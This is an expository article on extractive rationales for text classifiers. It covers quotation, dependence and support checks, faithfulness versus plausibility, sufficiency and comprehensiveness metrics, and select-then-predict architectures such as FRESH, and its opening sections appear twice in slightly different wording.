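# Extractive rationales: can the text spans given for a classifier's prediction be checked?

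## What an extractive rationale is and what there is to check

An extractive rationale is one or more words copied unchanged from a text and given as the reason for a computer model's decision about that text. For example, a program that labels a film review "negative" might mark the words "a tedious mess" as its rationale. Researchers have built models that produce such rationales since at least 2016, and it is now common to get them by asking a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to quote its evidence. Either way, a reader can check whether the quoted words appear in the original text. This is the easiest of several things a reader might want to check.

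Most of the decisions discussed here are text classification, where a model takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed set. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives sentiment analysis (is this review positive or negative?) and spam detection as typical examples. A probabilistic classifier also returns a probability for each label, say 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive". These probabilities can show a change in the model's output even when the label stays the same.

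Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Words and Tokens* that new words keep appearing however much text one collects, so a model with a fixed list of whole words would constantly encounter words missing from its list. Parts of words can be recombined to cover them. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, and an extractive rationale is one or more spans.

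The usual definition goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A rationale in their sense is a subset of the input words that meets two conditions. The words form short, coherent pieces of text, and they suffice for the prediction on their own, as a substitute for the whole. Their example is a beer review whose author gave five stars for looks. A model that predicts the five stars should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave the remarks about caramel aroma behind. Other writers call the same thing a highlight, or simply evidence. (Some avoid "rationale" on purpose, because it suggests that the model had a human sort of intention in choosing the words.)

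The main alternative to an extractive rationale is a free-text explanation, which the model writes in its own words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives an example that needs free text. One sentence describes a race dog running on a track, another describes the dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No selection of words from the two sentences contains that fact. A free-text explanation can supply the missing step, but the step it supplies may be false.

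### Three sources of rationales

In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and marks each token as in or out, and a predictor returns a label using only the tokens marked in. In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the selector turns the input $x$ into a mask $h$ of ones and zeros, and the predictor computes the label from $h \odot x$, the input with every zero-marked token blanked out. Lei and colleagues train the two parts together, rewarding accurate labels and short selections, without any human-marked examples. The predictor never receives the words outside the mask, but the selector has processed them before it marks anything.

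Post hoc attribution takes a finished model that uses the full text as input and scores how much each token mattered to a prediction the model has made. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods into families. Some delete or replace a token and record how the output changes. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.

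All of these yield a score per token, and researchers must then decide which tokens to include in the rationale. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) kept as many top-scoring tokens as human annotators had marked on average in each dataset. That cut-off seems sensible, but it is the researchers' choice, not a fact about the model.

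A user can get an extractive rationale from a language model by asking for one. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) prompted two commercial models, GPT-4 and Gemini, to return a label and a list of the parts of the document that support it. Rationales obtained this way, called self-explanations, are popular largely because they need no special architecture or access to the model's internals. However, the model generates the label and the quoted text one after the other, and nothing ensures that the quoted text is related to whatever produced the label.

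### The barbecue comment

Elbakian and Carton use an invented example to show the value of quotation. Someone posts a comment about eating "great barbecue from a new restaurant", with a swear word before "great" for emphasis. A content moderation model labels the comment "Remove", which is a mistake because the comment attacks nobody. A human reviewer then audits the decision with only the label and the model's explanation.

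The free-text explanation is that the comment uses the swear word, "which is a personal attack". A chain-of-thought version (reasoning written out step by step before the answer) adds that the platform's rules forbid personal attacks, so the comment must be removed. Both explanations are coherent. The reviewer knows that people use this word as an insult and has no reason to object, because both explanations replace the sentence with a description of it, and the description is wrong. The extractive version is the sentence itself, and anyone who reads it sees that the customer is happy and isn't attacking anyone.

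The example makes quotation look slightly better than it is. The quoted span is a whole sentence; if the model had quoted only the swear word, the reviewer would be no better off than with the free-text reason. The reviewer has also refuted only the quoted evidence, which doesn't always refute the decision. If the comment ran to three paragraphs and insulted somebody in the last of them, "Remove" would be the right label with a bad quotation attached. Refuting the evidence is enough to refute the decision for a one-line comment, but for a long court file the reviewer would have to read on.

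Still, the case is good for pulling apart three checks that are easy to run together.

The quotation check tests whether the span occurs in the input. A computer can do this by string matching, as Elbakian and Carton did with their models' answers. It takes little compute and needs no judgement or access to the model. It catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. For example, the span "recommend this" passes if the input is "I would not recommend this".

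The dependence check tests whether the prediction depended on the span. Reading cannot settle this. Someone has to rerun the model on an altered text, for instance with the swear word taken out, and see whether it still predicts "Remove". The barbecue example can't be checked this way because its model is imaginary. A filter that had learned to catch restaurant advertising would have removed the same comment and could have come with the same quotation, even though the swear word is the more obvious explanation.

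To check support, the reader judges whether the span justifies the label. This requires knowledge of the task's rules, such as what counts as a personal attack on the platform, but no knowledge of the model.

A span can pass any one of these checks and fail another. The barbecue sentence passes the quotation check and fails the support check. Suppose instead that a classifier removes every comment containing a web link, and one of those comments also contains a real insult. If the explanation quotes the insult, the span passes the quotation and support checks but fails the dependence check, because the classifier would have removed the comment without the insult. It will also remove the next harmless comment with a link. An invented quotation fails the quotation check, though it might justify the label if it were in the text. The dependence check can't be run on it because there is nothing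 to delete.

A failed support check does not show that the explanation is defective. If the imaginary moderation model did react to the swear word, the barbecue sentence accurately shows the basis for a bad decision, and it should fail the check.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The research literature uses two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, that partly overlap with these checks. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The standard statement of this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

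An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an extra component that writes a textual explanation of a model's decision, after training on explanations written by humans. Its output will sound right because it was trained to sound like those humans, but nothing guarantees any connection to the decision. They worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

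They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the evidence humans marked for the correct label doesn't measure faithfulness either. When a model gets the answer wrong, a faithful explanation of its reasoning may look nothing like what a sensible annotator would mark.

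I think of the dependence check as only part of faithfulness here, because we can know that a prediction depended on a span without knowing how the model used it.

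## What an extractive rationale is and what there is to check

An extractive rationale is a passage or a few words copied unchanged from a text and offered as the reason for a computer model's decision about that text. For example, a program that labels a film review "negative" might mark the words "a tedious mess" as its rationale. Researchers have built models that produce such rationales since at least 2016, and more recently they have begun asking large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) to quote their evidence. In both cases, a reader can compare the rationale with the original text. Confirming that the words appear there is the easiest of several checks a reader might want to make.

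Most of the decisions in question are text classification, in which a model takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed set. In the textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give sentiment analysis (is this review positive or negative?) and spam detection as typical examples. A probabilistic classifier also returns a probability for each label, say 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive". The probabilities are useful because they show changes in a model's output even when the label stays the same.

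Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Words and Tokens* that a fixed list of whole words would always be incomplete, because new words keep appearing however much text one collects. Parts of words can be combined to cover these new words. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, and an extractive rationale is one or more spans.

The usual definition goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A rationale in their sense is a subset of the input words that meets two conditions. The words form short, coherent pieces of text, and they suffice for the prediction on their own, as a substitute for the whole. Their example is a beer review whose author gave five stars for looks. A model that predicts the five stars should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and leave the remarks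 about caramel aroma behind. Other writers call the same thing a highlight, or simply evidence. (Some avoid "rationale" on purpose, because it suggests that the model had a human sort of intention in choosing the words.)

The main alternative is a free-text explanation, which the model writes in its own words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, gives an example in which one sentence describes a race dog running on a track, another has the dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". The human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No selection of words from the two sentences contains that fact. Free text can supply such a missing step, but the step it supplies may be false.

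### Where rationales come from

A select-then-predict model has two parts. The selector reads the whole text and marks each token as in or out, and the predictor returns a label using only the tokens marked in. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the selector as turning the input $x$ into a mask $h$ of ones and zeros, and the predictor as computing the label from $h \odot x$, the input with every zero-marked token blanked out. Lei and colleagues train the two parts together, rewarding accurate labels and short selections, without any human-marked examples. Words outside the mask cannot reach the predictor, but the selector has processed them before it marks any tokens.

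Post hoc attribution is applied after a trained model has read the full text and made a prediction. It scores how much each token mattered to that prediction. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), sorts the methods into families. Some delete or replace a token and record how the output changes. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens.

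All of these yield a score per token, and someone still has to turn the scores into a rationale. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) kept the k top-scoring tokens, where k was the average number that human annotators had marked in each dataset. That cut-off seems sensible, but the researchers chose it rather than deriving it from the model.

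Prompting a language model is enough to get an extractive rationale. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) prompted two commercial models, GPT-4 and Gemini, to return a label and a list of the parts of the document that support it. This kind of rationale, called a self-explanation, needs no special architecture or access to the model's internals. But the model generates the label and the quoted words one after the other, and nothing ensures that the quoted words are related to whatever produced the label.

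### The barbecue comment

Elbakian and Carton use an invented example to show the value of quotation. Someone comments that they just had some "great barbecue from a new restaurant", with a swear word before "great" for emphasis. A content moderation model wrongly labels the comment "Remove", although it attacks nobody. Suppose a human reviewer then audits the decision and sees only the label and the model's explanation.

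In the free-text version, the explanation is that the comment uses the swear word, "which is a personal attack". A chain-of-thought version (reasoning written out step by step before the answer) adds that the platform's rules forbid personal attacks, so the comment must be removed. Both explanations are coherent. The reviewer knows that people use this word as an insult and has no reason to object, because each explanation replaces the sentence with a mistaken description of it. The extractive version is the sentence itself, so anyone who reads it sees that the customer is happy and isn't attacking anyone.

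The example makes quotation look slightly better than it is. The model quoted a whole sentence; if it had quoted only the swear word, the reviewer would be no better off than with the free-text reason. The reviewer has also refuted only the evidence for the decision. If the comment ran for three paragraphs and insulted somebody in the last one, "Remove" would be the right label even though the quotation didn't support it. Refuting the evidence is enough to refute the decision when the text is a one-line comment, but with a long court file the reviewer would have to read the rest.

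Still, the case is good for pulling apart three checks that are easy to run together.

The quotation check tests whether the span occurs in the input. A computer can do this by string matching, as Elbakian and Carton did with their models' answers. The check takes little computation, requires no judgement or access to the model, and catches invented quotations. It does not catch misleading ones, such as "recommend this" taken from "I would not recommend this".

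The dependence check tests whether the prediction depended on the span. Somebody has to run the model again on an altered text, for instance with the swear word taken out, and see whether the prediction is still "Remove". Reading alone cannot settle this. In the barbecue example, the swear word seems the likely reason for the removal, but a filter that had learned to catch restaurant advertising would have removed the same comment and could have come with the same quotation. The model in that example is imaginary, so the check cannot be run on it.

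The support check is whether the span justifies the label. To judge this, the reader needs to know the rules of the task, such as what counts as a personal attack on the platform, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

A span can pass one of these checks and fail another. The barbecue sentence passes the quotation check but fails the support check. A span can also pass both of those and fail the dependence check. Suppose a classifier removes every comment that contains a web link, and one of those comments also contains a real insult. If the explanation quotes the insult, the span is in the text and justifies removal, but the prediction didn't depend on it, and the classifier will also remove the next harmless comment with a link. An invented quotation might justify the label if it were in the text, but the dependence check can't be run on it because there is nothing to delete.

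An explanation can fail the support check and still be accurate. If the imaginary moderation model did react to the swear word, then the barbecue sentence correctly shows what led to a bad decision, and it should fail the support check.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The research literature uses two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, that partly overlap with these checks. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The standard statement of the distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

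An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an extra component that explains a model's decisions in text and is trained on explanations written by humans. Its explanations will tend to sound right because it was trained to imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees that they have any connection to the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there.

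They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with human-marked evidence for the correct label doesn't help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may look nothing like that evidence. They also don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match the model's reasoning. They would rather ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs.

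The dependence check tests only part of faithfulness, since a prediction can depend on a span in more than one way. The support check is close to plausibility, but a span can convince people without justifying the label. Researchers often measure plausibility by overlap with human-marked evidence, as *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) does for crisis tweets. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a plausible rationale from a language model is evidence that the model can write rationales, but not evidence of what drove its decision.

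Quotations from a prompted model do badly by this standard, as Elbakian and Carton concede. They turn instead from internal faithfulness to external faithfulness, names taken from internal and external validity in experimental design. Internal faithfulness concerns what a reader can learn about the prediction from the explanation. External faithfulness concerns what the *correctness* of the explanation indicates about the correctness of the prediction. If bad quotations usually accompany wrong labels, and good quotations right ones, then a reviewer who spots a bad quotation has reason to distrust the label, regardless of how the model produced it.

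*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, but the highlights would be worthless as an account of the model's reasoning. The example supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how well users perform. It is also close to a pure case of external faithfulness without internal faithfulness, and someone who only wanted to be alerted to wrong answers might be quite content with such a system.

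External faithfulness is a statistical property, so a single case can't establish it. The barbecue comment fits the pattern, because its label is wrong and the quotation fails to support that label. Showing that the pattern holds requires a batch of texts with known correct labels and human-marked evidence, and the result may differ from one kind of text to another.

### Putting numbers on dependence

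DeYoung and colleagues turned the dependence check into two scores. Both measure how changing the text affects the probability $p$ of the label that the model predicted from the full text.

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale removed})$$

Suppose a model labels a review "negative" with probability 0.90. That probability is 0.85 when the input is only the rationale, and 0.40 when the input is the review with the rationale removed. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

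A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone almost reproduces the prediction. The name is misleading, since a more sufficient rationale gets a smaller score. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model lost much of its confidence when the rationale was removed. With only two labels, 0.40 means that the prediction has flipped to "positive". Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model grew more confident without the rationale, which is odd if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction.

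Neither score is very useful without a limit on the rationale's length. If the rationale is the entire text, its sufficiency is exactly zero and removing it leaves the model with no text, but the reader learns nothing. The definition therefore specifies short pieces of text.

Comprehensiveness scores can mislead when a text repeats its evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer is "not going to waste any more words on it". If only the "horrendous" phrase is marked, the rationale is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the remaining text still sounds negative. With invented numbers, a model might return 0.90 for the full review, 0.88 for the phrase alone and 0.86 for the rest, giving a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.04. DeYoung and colleagues read a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that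 the rationale did not influence the prediction. That reading could be wrong here, because the model may have relied on the marked phrase when it was present and on the remaining text when it was removed.

When a method scores tokens instead of picking spans, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They report neither score for select-then-predict models because the predictor sees only the rationale by design.

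Both measures are still in use. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts, and the study of crisis tweets adapts them to posts with pictures by masking words outside the rationale with asterisks and blurring the rest of the image. Sun recommends treating them as specific diagnostic tests, because removing words can make the input unnatural or take away context the model needs. Both measures also require the model's probabilities, so if a provider returns only the label, an outsider can see little more than whether the label changes.

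### Disputing, debugging, taking advice

The most important check depends on what the rationale is for. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking its advice. All three need the quotation check first, because an extractive rationale must consist of text from the input.

Somebody disputing a decision may say, as the barbecue commenter does, "given these words, I would have expected a different outcome". The support check is enough for that complaint. Somebody else may complain that the model wrongly ignored another passage. This is a claim about the model, so it needs the dependence check, because a passage missing from the rationale may still have influenced the prediction.

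A developer debugging a model needs the dependence check to tell whether the model used the wrong part of the text or misclassified the right part, because the two errors need different fixes. If the moderation model is reacting to restaurant advertising, a developer who trusts the quotation and adds training examples of friendly swearing won't fix the error.

A person taking advice from the model does not know the correct label, so they cannot start from it. They can check whether the span looks like something that ought to matter and trust the model more or less accordingly. A rationale made of commas and "the", for example, should lower their trust. This is another support check, but more depends on it here because the reader is using the span to decide whether to believe the label. That inference is sound only if the model's bad evidence and wrong labels tend to occur together, and the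 reader needs the model's record on similar texts to know whether they do.

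## Evidence from design: models that predict from the selected text alone

The dependence check usually means rerunning a model on altered text. A select-then-predict model avoids part of that work, because its predictor never receives the words outside the rationale and so cannot have used them. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call such a rationale faithful by construction. This argument holds even if no one understands how the predictor works.

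The guarantee that a prediction used only the selected text does not carry over to a heat map drawn on an ordinary classifier. In networks such as BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that most of the later work here builds on, each layer recomputes every word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) from the words around it. By the last layers, the vector at "amber" may hold information from anywhere in the review, so a high score at that position is weak evidence that the word itself affected the prediction. Removing the unselected text before the predictor runs avoids this problem.

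### Training a selector without marked examples

Lei and colleagues, whose names for the two parts are generator and encoder, mainly tested the design on beer reviews. The task was to predict the reviewer's rating of one aspect, such as the beer's look, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one review goes like this:

1. The selector reads the review forwards and backwards and gives each word a probability of being kept.
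2. It draws a mask $z$ at random from those probabilities, with 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one. In one version, each draw also takes account of the draws before it, which makes it easier to keep whole phrases.
3. The predictor reads the kept words and returns a rating $\hat{y}$.
4. The training program computes a cost and adjusts both networks to lower it.

The cost has three terms:

$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

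The first term is the squared error against the reviewer's rating $y$. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it penalises scattered selections. The researchers choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The squared error compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating, not with what a model would have predicted from the full text. The formula rewards sufficiency on average over the training reviews but doesn't guarantee it for any one of them.

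### The two penalties on ten words

In an invented example, the sentence "The beer pours a lovely deep amber but smells stale" has a rating of 0.90 for look. Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice that, so the example uses weights of 0.0003 and 0.0006. Its predictor is off by 0.02 whenever the selected text includes both "lovely" and "amber", and by 0.20 when no text is selected.

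| Words kept | Number kept | Switches | Penalties | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely deep amber" | 3 | 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| "beer", "lovely", "amber" | 3 | 6 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| the whole sentence | 10 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

The phrase and the scattered words are equally long, but the scattered words have four more switches, which almost double the penalty. Their penalty is even higher than the whole sentence's, which has no switches. But the average beer review has 145 words, so keeping a whole review would add a penalty of 0.0435, about five times the mean squared error of the best full-text model that Lei and colleagues trained (0.0087).

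If the rationale were "lovely" alone, the penalty for one word and two switches would be 0.0015. If the predictor then missed by 0.03, the squared error would be 0.0009 and the total 0.0024, slightly less than for the full phrase. Training would therefore favour dropping "deep amber", even though those words make the prediction better. The cost function favours a small selection that predicts well enough over one that includes all the evidence, so a phrase's absence from the rationale doesn't show that it was irrelevant.

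### Why training needs sampling

Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a hard choice between 0 and 1 blocks those gradients. Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of ways around the problem, that the gradient of such a choice is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the remaining points. Suppose a selector keeps every word that scores above 0.5, and its score for "deep" rises from 0.61 to 0.62. The word is still selected, so the prediction doesn't change and training gets no information about whether the higher score is better.

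Lei and colleagues minimise the average cost over all the masks that the selector might draw, because this average does change smoothly with the probabilities. But ten words already allow 1,024 masks, and 145 words allow more than $10^{43}$. Nobody can add those up, so the training program draws a few masks and estimates the gradient from them:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

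Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's adjustable numbers and $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability of drawing mask $z$ for text $x$. In effect, training shifts probability from sampled masks with high loss to those with low loss. It uses only the value of the loss, so no gradient has to pass through the mask. This method, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

The estimate is noisy. Early in training, a good phrase can score poorly because the predictor hasn't yet learned to use it. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the design with BERT and trained it five times to classify the sentiment of single sentences, changing only the random seed. Its F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

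### A mask that lets gradients through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that is partly continuous. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The program draws a number $u$ evenly from between 0 and 1, and computes

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

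The first formula gives a value between 0 and 1, the second stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.057$, which becomes a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1.076, which becomes exactly 1. At these settings, a word's mask value is exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and between 0 and 1 the rest of the time.

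All the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on the selector. For a given $u$, the mask value varies smoothly with $a$ and $b$ except where it is clipped, so gradients of the prediction error can be passed back to the selector. The expected number of kept words also has an exact formula. Researchers can therefore set the share of text to keep and have the training program adjust the penalty weight until the model reaches it, whereas Lei and colleagues had to find suitable weights by trial.

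The drawback is that some mask values remain between 0 and 1 when the trained model is used. For a word with such a value, the predictor receives a weakened copy of the word's vector, but a highlight that only marks the word as selected doesn't show the weakening. Only words with a value of exactly 0 are excluded.

### FRESH: separate training for each part

Jain and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by never training the two parts together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages.

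The first step is to train an ordinary BERT classifier on the full texts and use it only to score tokens, by gradients or by attention (the weights with which the network mixes information from different tokens).

Next, they turn the scores into a rationale of fixed length $k$. One rule takes the $k$ highest-scoring tokens wherever they are, and another takes the $k$ consecutive tokens with the highest total score. Suppose in the beer sentence "lovely" scores 0.30, "stale" 0.25, "amber" 0.20, "smells" 0.05 and every other word 0.02. With $k = 3$, the first rule keeps "lovely", "amber" and "stale", while the second keeps "lovely deep amber", which totals 0.52.

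Finally, they train a new classifier that only ever sees the extracted text, both in training and in use.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. Even if attention is a poor guide to what influenced that classifier, the new one receives only the extracted words. The rationale therefore explains the new classifier, not the first one. FRESH can't explain why an existing full-text model rejected someone's application; it only provides a replacement model whose decisions come with excerpts.

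### What selection costs in accuracy

In early results, models did about as well with the selected text alone as with the full text. In a second task, Lei and colleagues searched a technical help forum for similar questions, and their model scored slightly higher with 12% of the words than with the whole body of the question (54.6 against 53.0 on a ranking measure). Using the question titles instead raised the score to 60.0. Bastings and colleagues sorted single sentences into five grades of sentiment and got 45.8% right with about 40% of the text, against 47.4% with all of it.

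Jain and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these early designs, on five tasks. The table gives F1 scores for the best variant of each method.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of news items | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
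| Sentiment of film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| True or false answers about a passage | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The percentages correspond to very different amounts of text. FRESH loses nine points when it keeps a fifth of a 17-token sentence, which is three or four tokens. It loses one point when it keeps 30 per cent of a film review, which is about 218 tokens and closer to a shortened review than a highlight.

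The design from Bastings and colleagues performed worse than FRESH on all four tasks where they were compared, though this may be due more to the experimental set-up than to the idea. Both older designs tended to end up keeping all of the text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues trimmed the designs' selections to the required length before classifying. They also note that blanking out word vectors may hurt training in BERT-style networks when most layers stay frozen, as in their experiments.

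A classifier can predict accurately from excerpts that wouldn't persuade a person. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to work out the label from an unbroken excerpt alone. For film reviews, the workers got 92% right with FRESH's excerpts, 84% with random ones of the same length and 99% with human-marked evidence. For the true-or-false questions, the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%. On that task, the classifier was almost as accurate with FRESH's excerpts as with the full text, even though those excerpts helped people little more than random ones did. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) point out in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* that the architecture ensures the prediction relies only on the rationale but doesn't ensure that the rationale is a plausible explanation. Whether the excerpt supports the label therefore still has to be checked separately.

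Recent models that predict from selected text alone can be almost as accurate as those that read the full text, at least on film reviews. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trained a BERT selector and a BERT predictor together on reviews cut to 256 tokens. With 9.7% of the text, or about 25 tokens, the model reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the same network with the full text. Both figures are averages over ten runs, and the gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

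The selector makes a hard choice about which text to pass to the predictor, but backpropagation uses the gradient of a soft version of that choice, as if no rounding had taken place. Wu describes this method, the straight-through estimator, as giving a biased gradient but working well in practice. The loss function has a term for length but none for scattered selection, so it doesn't push the 25 tokens to form phrases.

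Smaller networks lose more when they predict from the selected text alone. The two smaller BERT models in Dai and Goebel's experiments dropped by 0.8 and 1.4 points. When these models also learned from a larger model's selections and predictions, they beat their full-text scores (90.6% against 88.9% for one, 89.2% against 87.7% for the other). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full-text versions didn't have this extra training. Film sentiment is also an easy case. On photographs in 20 classes, the same design with a large network lost 11.7 points when it kept 15% of the image.

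Lei and colleagues' two-part design did worse in other recent reruns. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) found that it scored 0.930 on film reviews, where a standard classifier scored 0.965, and 0.753 against 0.776 on abstracts from invasion biology. The film test set has only about 200 reviews, so the gap there is roughly seven reviews. Their own model matches the standard classifier because it is itself a standard classifier, which predicts from the full text and also learns to mark the important tokens. They argue that this is more faithful, since the rationale determines the decision instead of explaining it when a predictor is trained on excerpts. The argument has some merit, but their model no longer excludes unmarked text from the prediction. Whether its predictions depend on the marked tokens therefore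 has to be measured, and the results can be poor on the next text.

Pretrained networks can also make selection harder. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that on beer aroma, the text selected by Lei and colleagues' design overlapped less with human-marked evidence when the design used BERT (an F1 of 32.0 out of 100) than when it used a small recurrent network (41.8). They attribute this to BERT's mixing of context, which makes the vectors of different tokens so alike by the last layer that it is hard to distinguish a useful word from a comma.

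To fix this, they select tokens in the middle of the network, where the vectors are still distinct, and drop the rest in stages. Keeping about a fifth of each review, the model predicted ratings of a beer's appearance with 86.3% accuracy using the standard BERT and 92.1% using a larger one. They don't report accuracy on the full text, so we can't tell how much selection reduced it.

### What the design guarantees

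*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) use the term "certification of exclusion", which they credit to Yu and colleagues (2021), for the guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole model.

The model is $f(g(x) \odot x)$, where $g$ is the selector and $f$ the predictor. Suppose the selector keeps "lovely deep amber" and someone changes the unselected word "stale" to "wonderful". If the mask stays the same, the rating for look cannot change, because the predictor's input is identical. But the selector also takes the changed sentence as input and may choose different words, which could change the rating. An unselected word can therefore affect the prediction by affecting the selection, and a dependence check on the whole model can find that influence. In the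 extreme case, the selector predicts the label itself and encodes it in its choice of words, a danger that Dai and Goebel acknowledge in their own model.

The guarantee also depends on when the model removes the dropped words. Dai and Goebel replace them with zeros before the predictor processes the input, which leaves gaps that show where the words were. Yuan and colleagues use a network's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor. Their equations apply the mask to the original input, which keeps the dropped words from reaching the predictor. If the later layers instead received the kept tokens' vectors from the earlier layers, those vectors would already contain traces of the dropped words.

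Withholding the rest of the text also doesn't show that the predictor used everything it received. Dai and Goebel write that the selected features "are actually the features used for the prediction", which is a slight overstatement. The predictor used nothing else, but given 218 tokens of a film review, it may have relied on only three.

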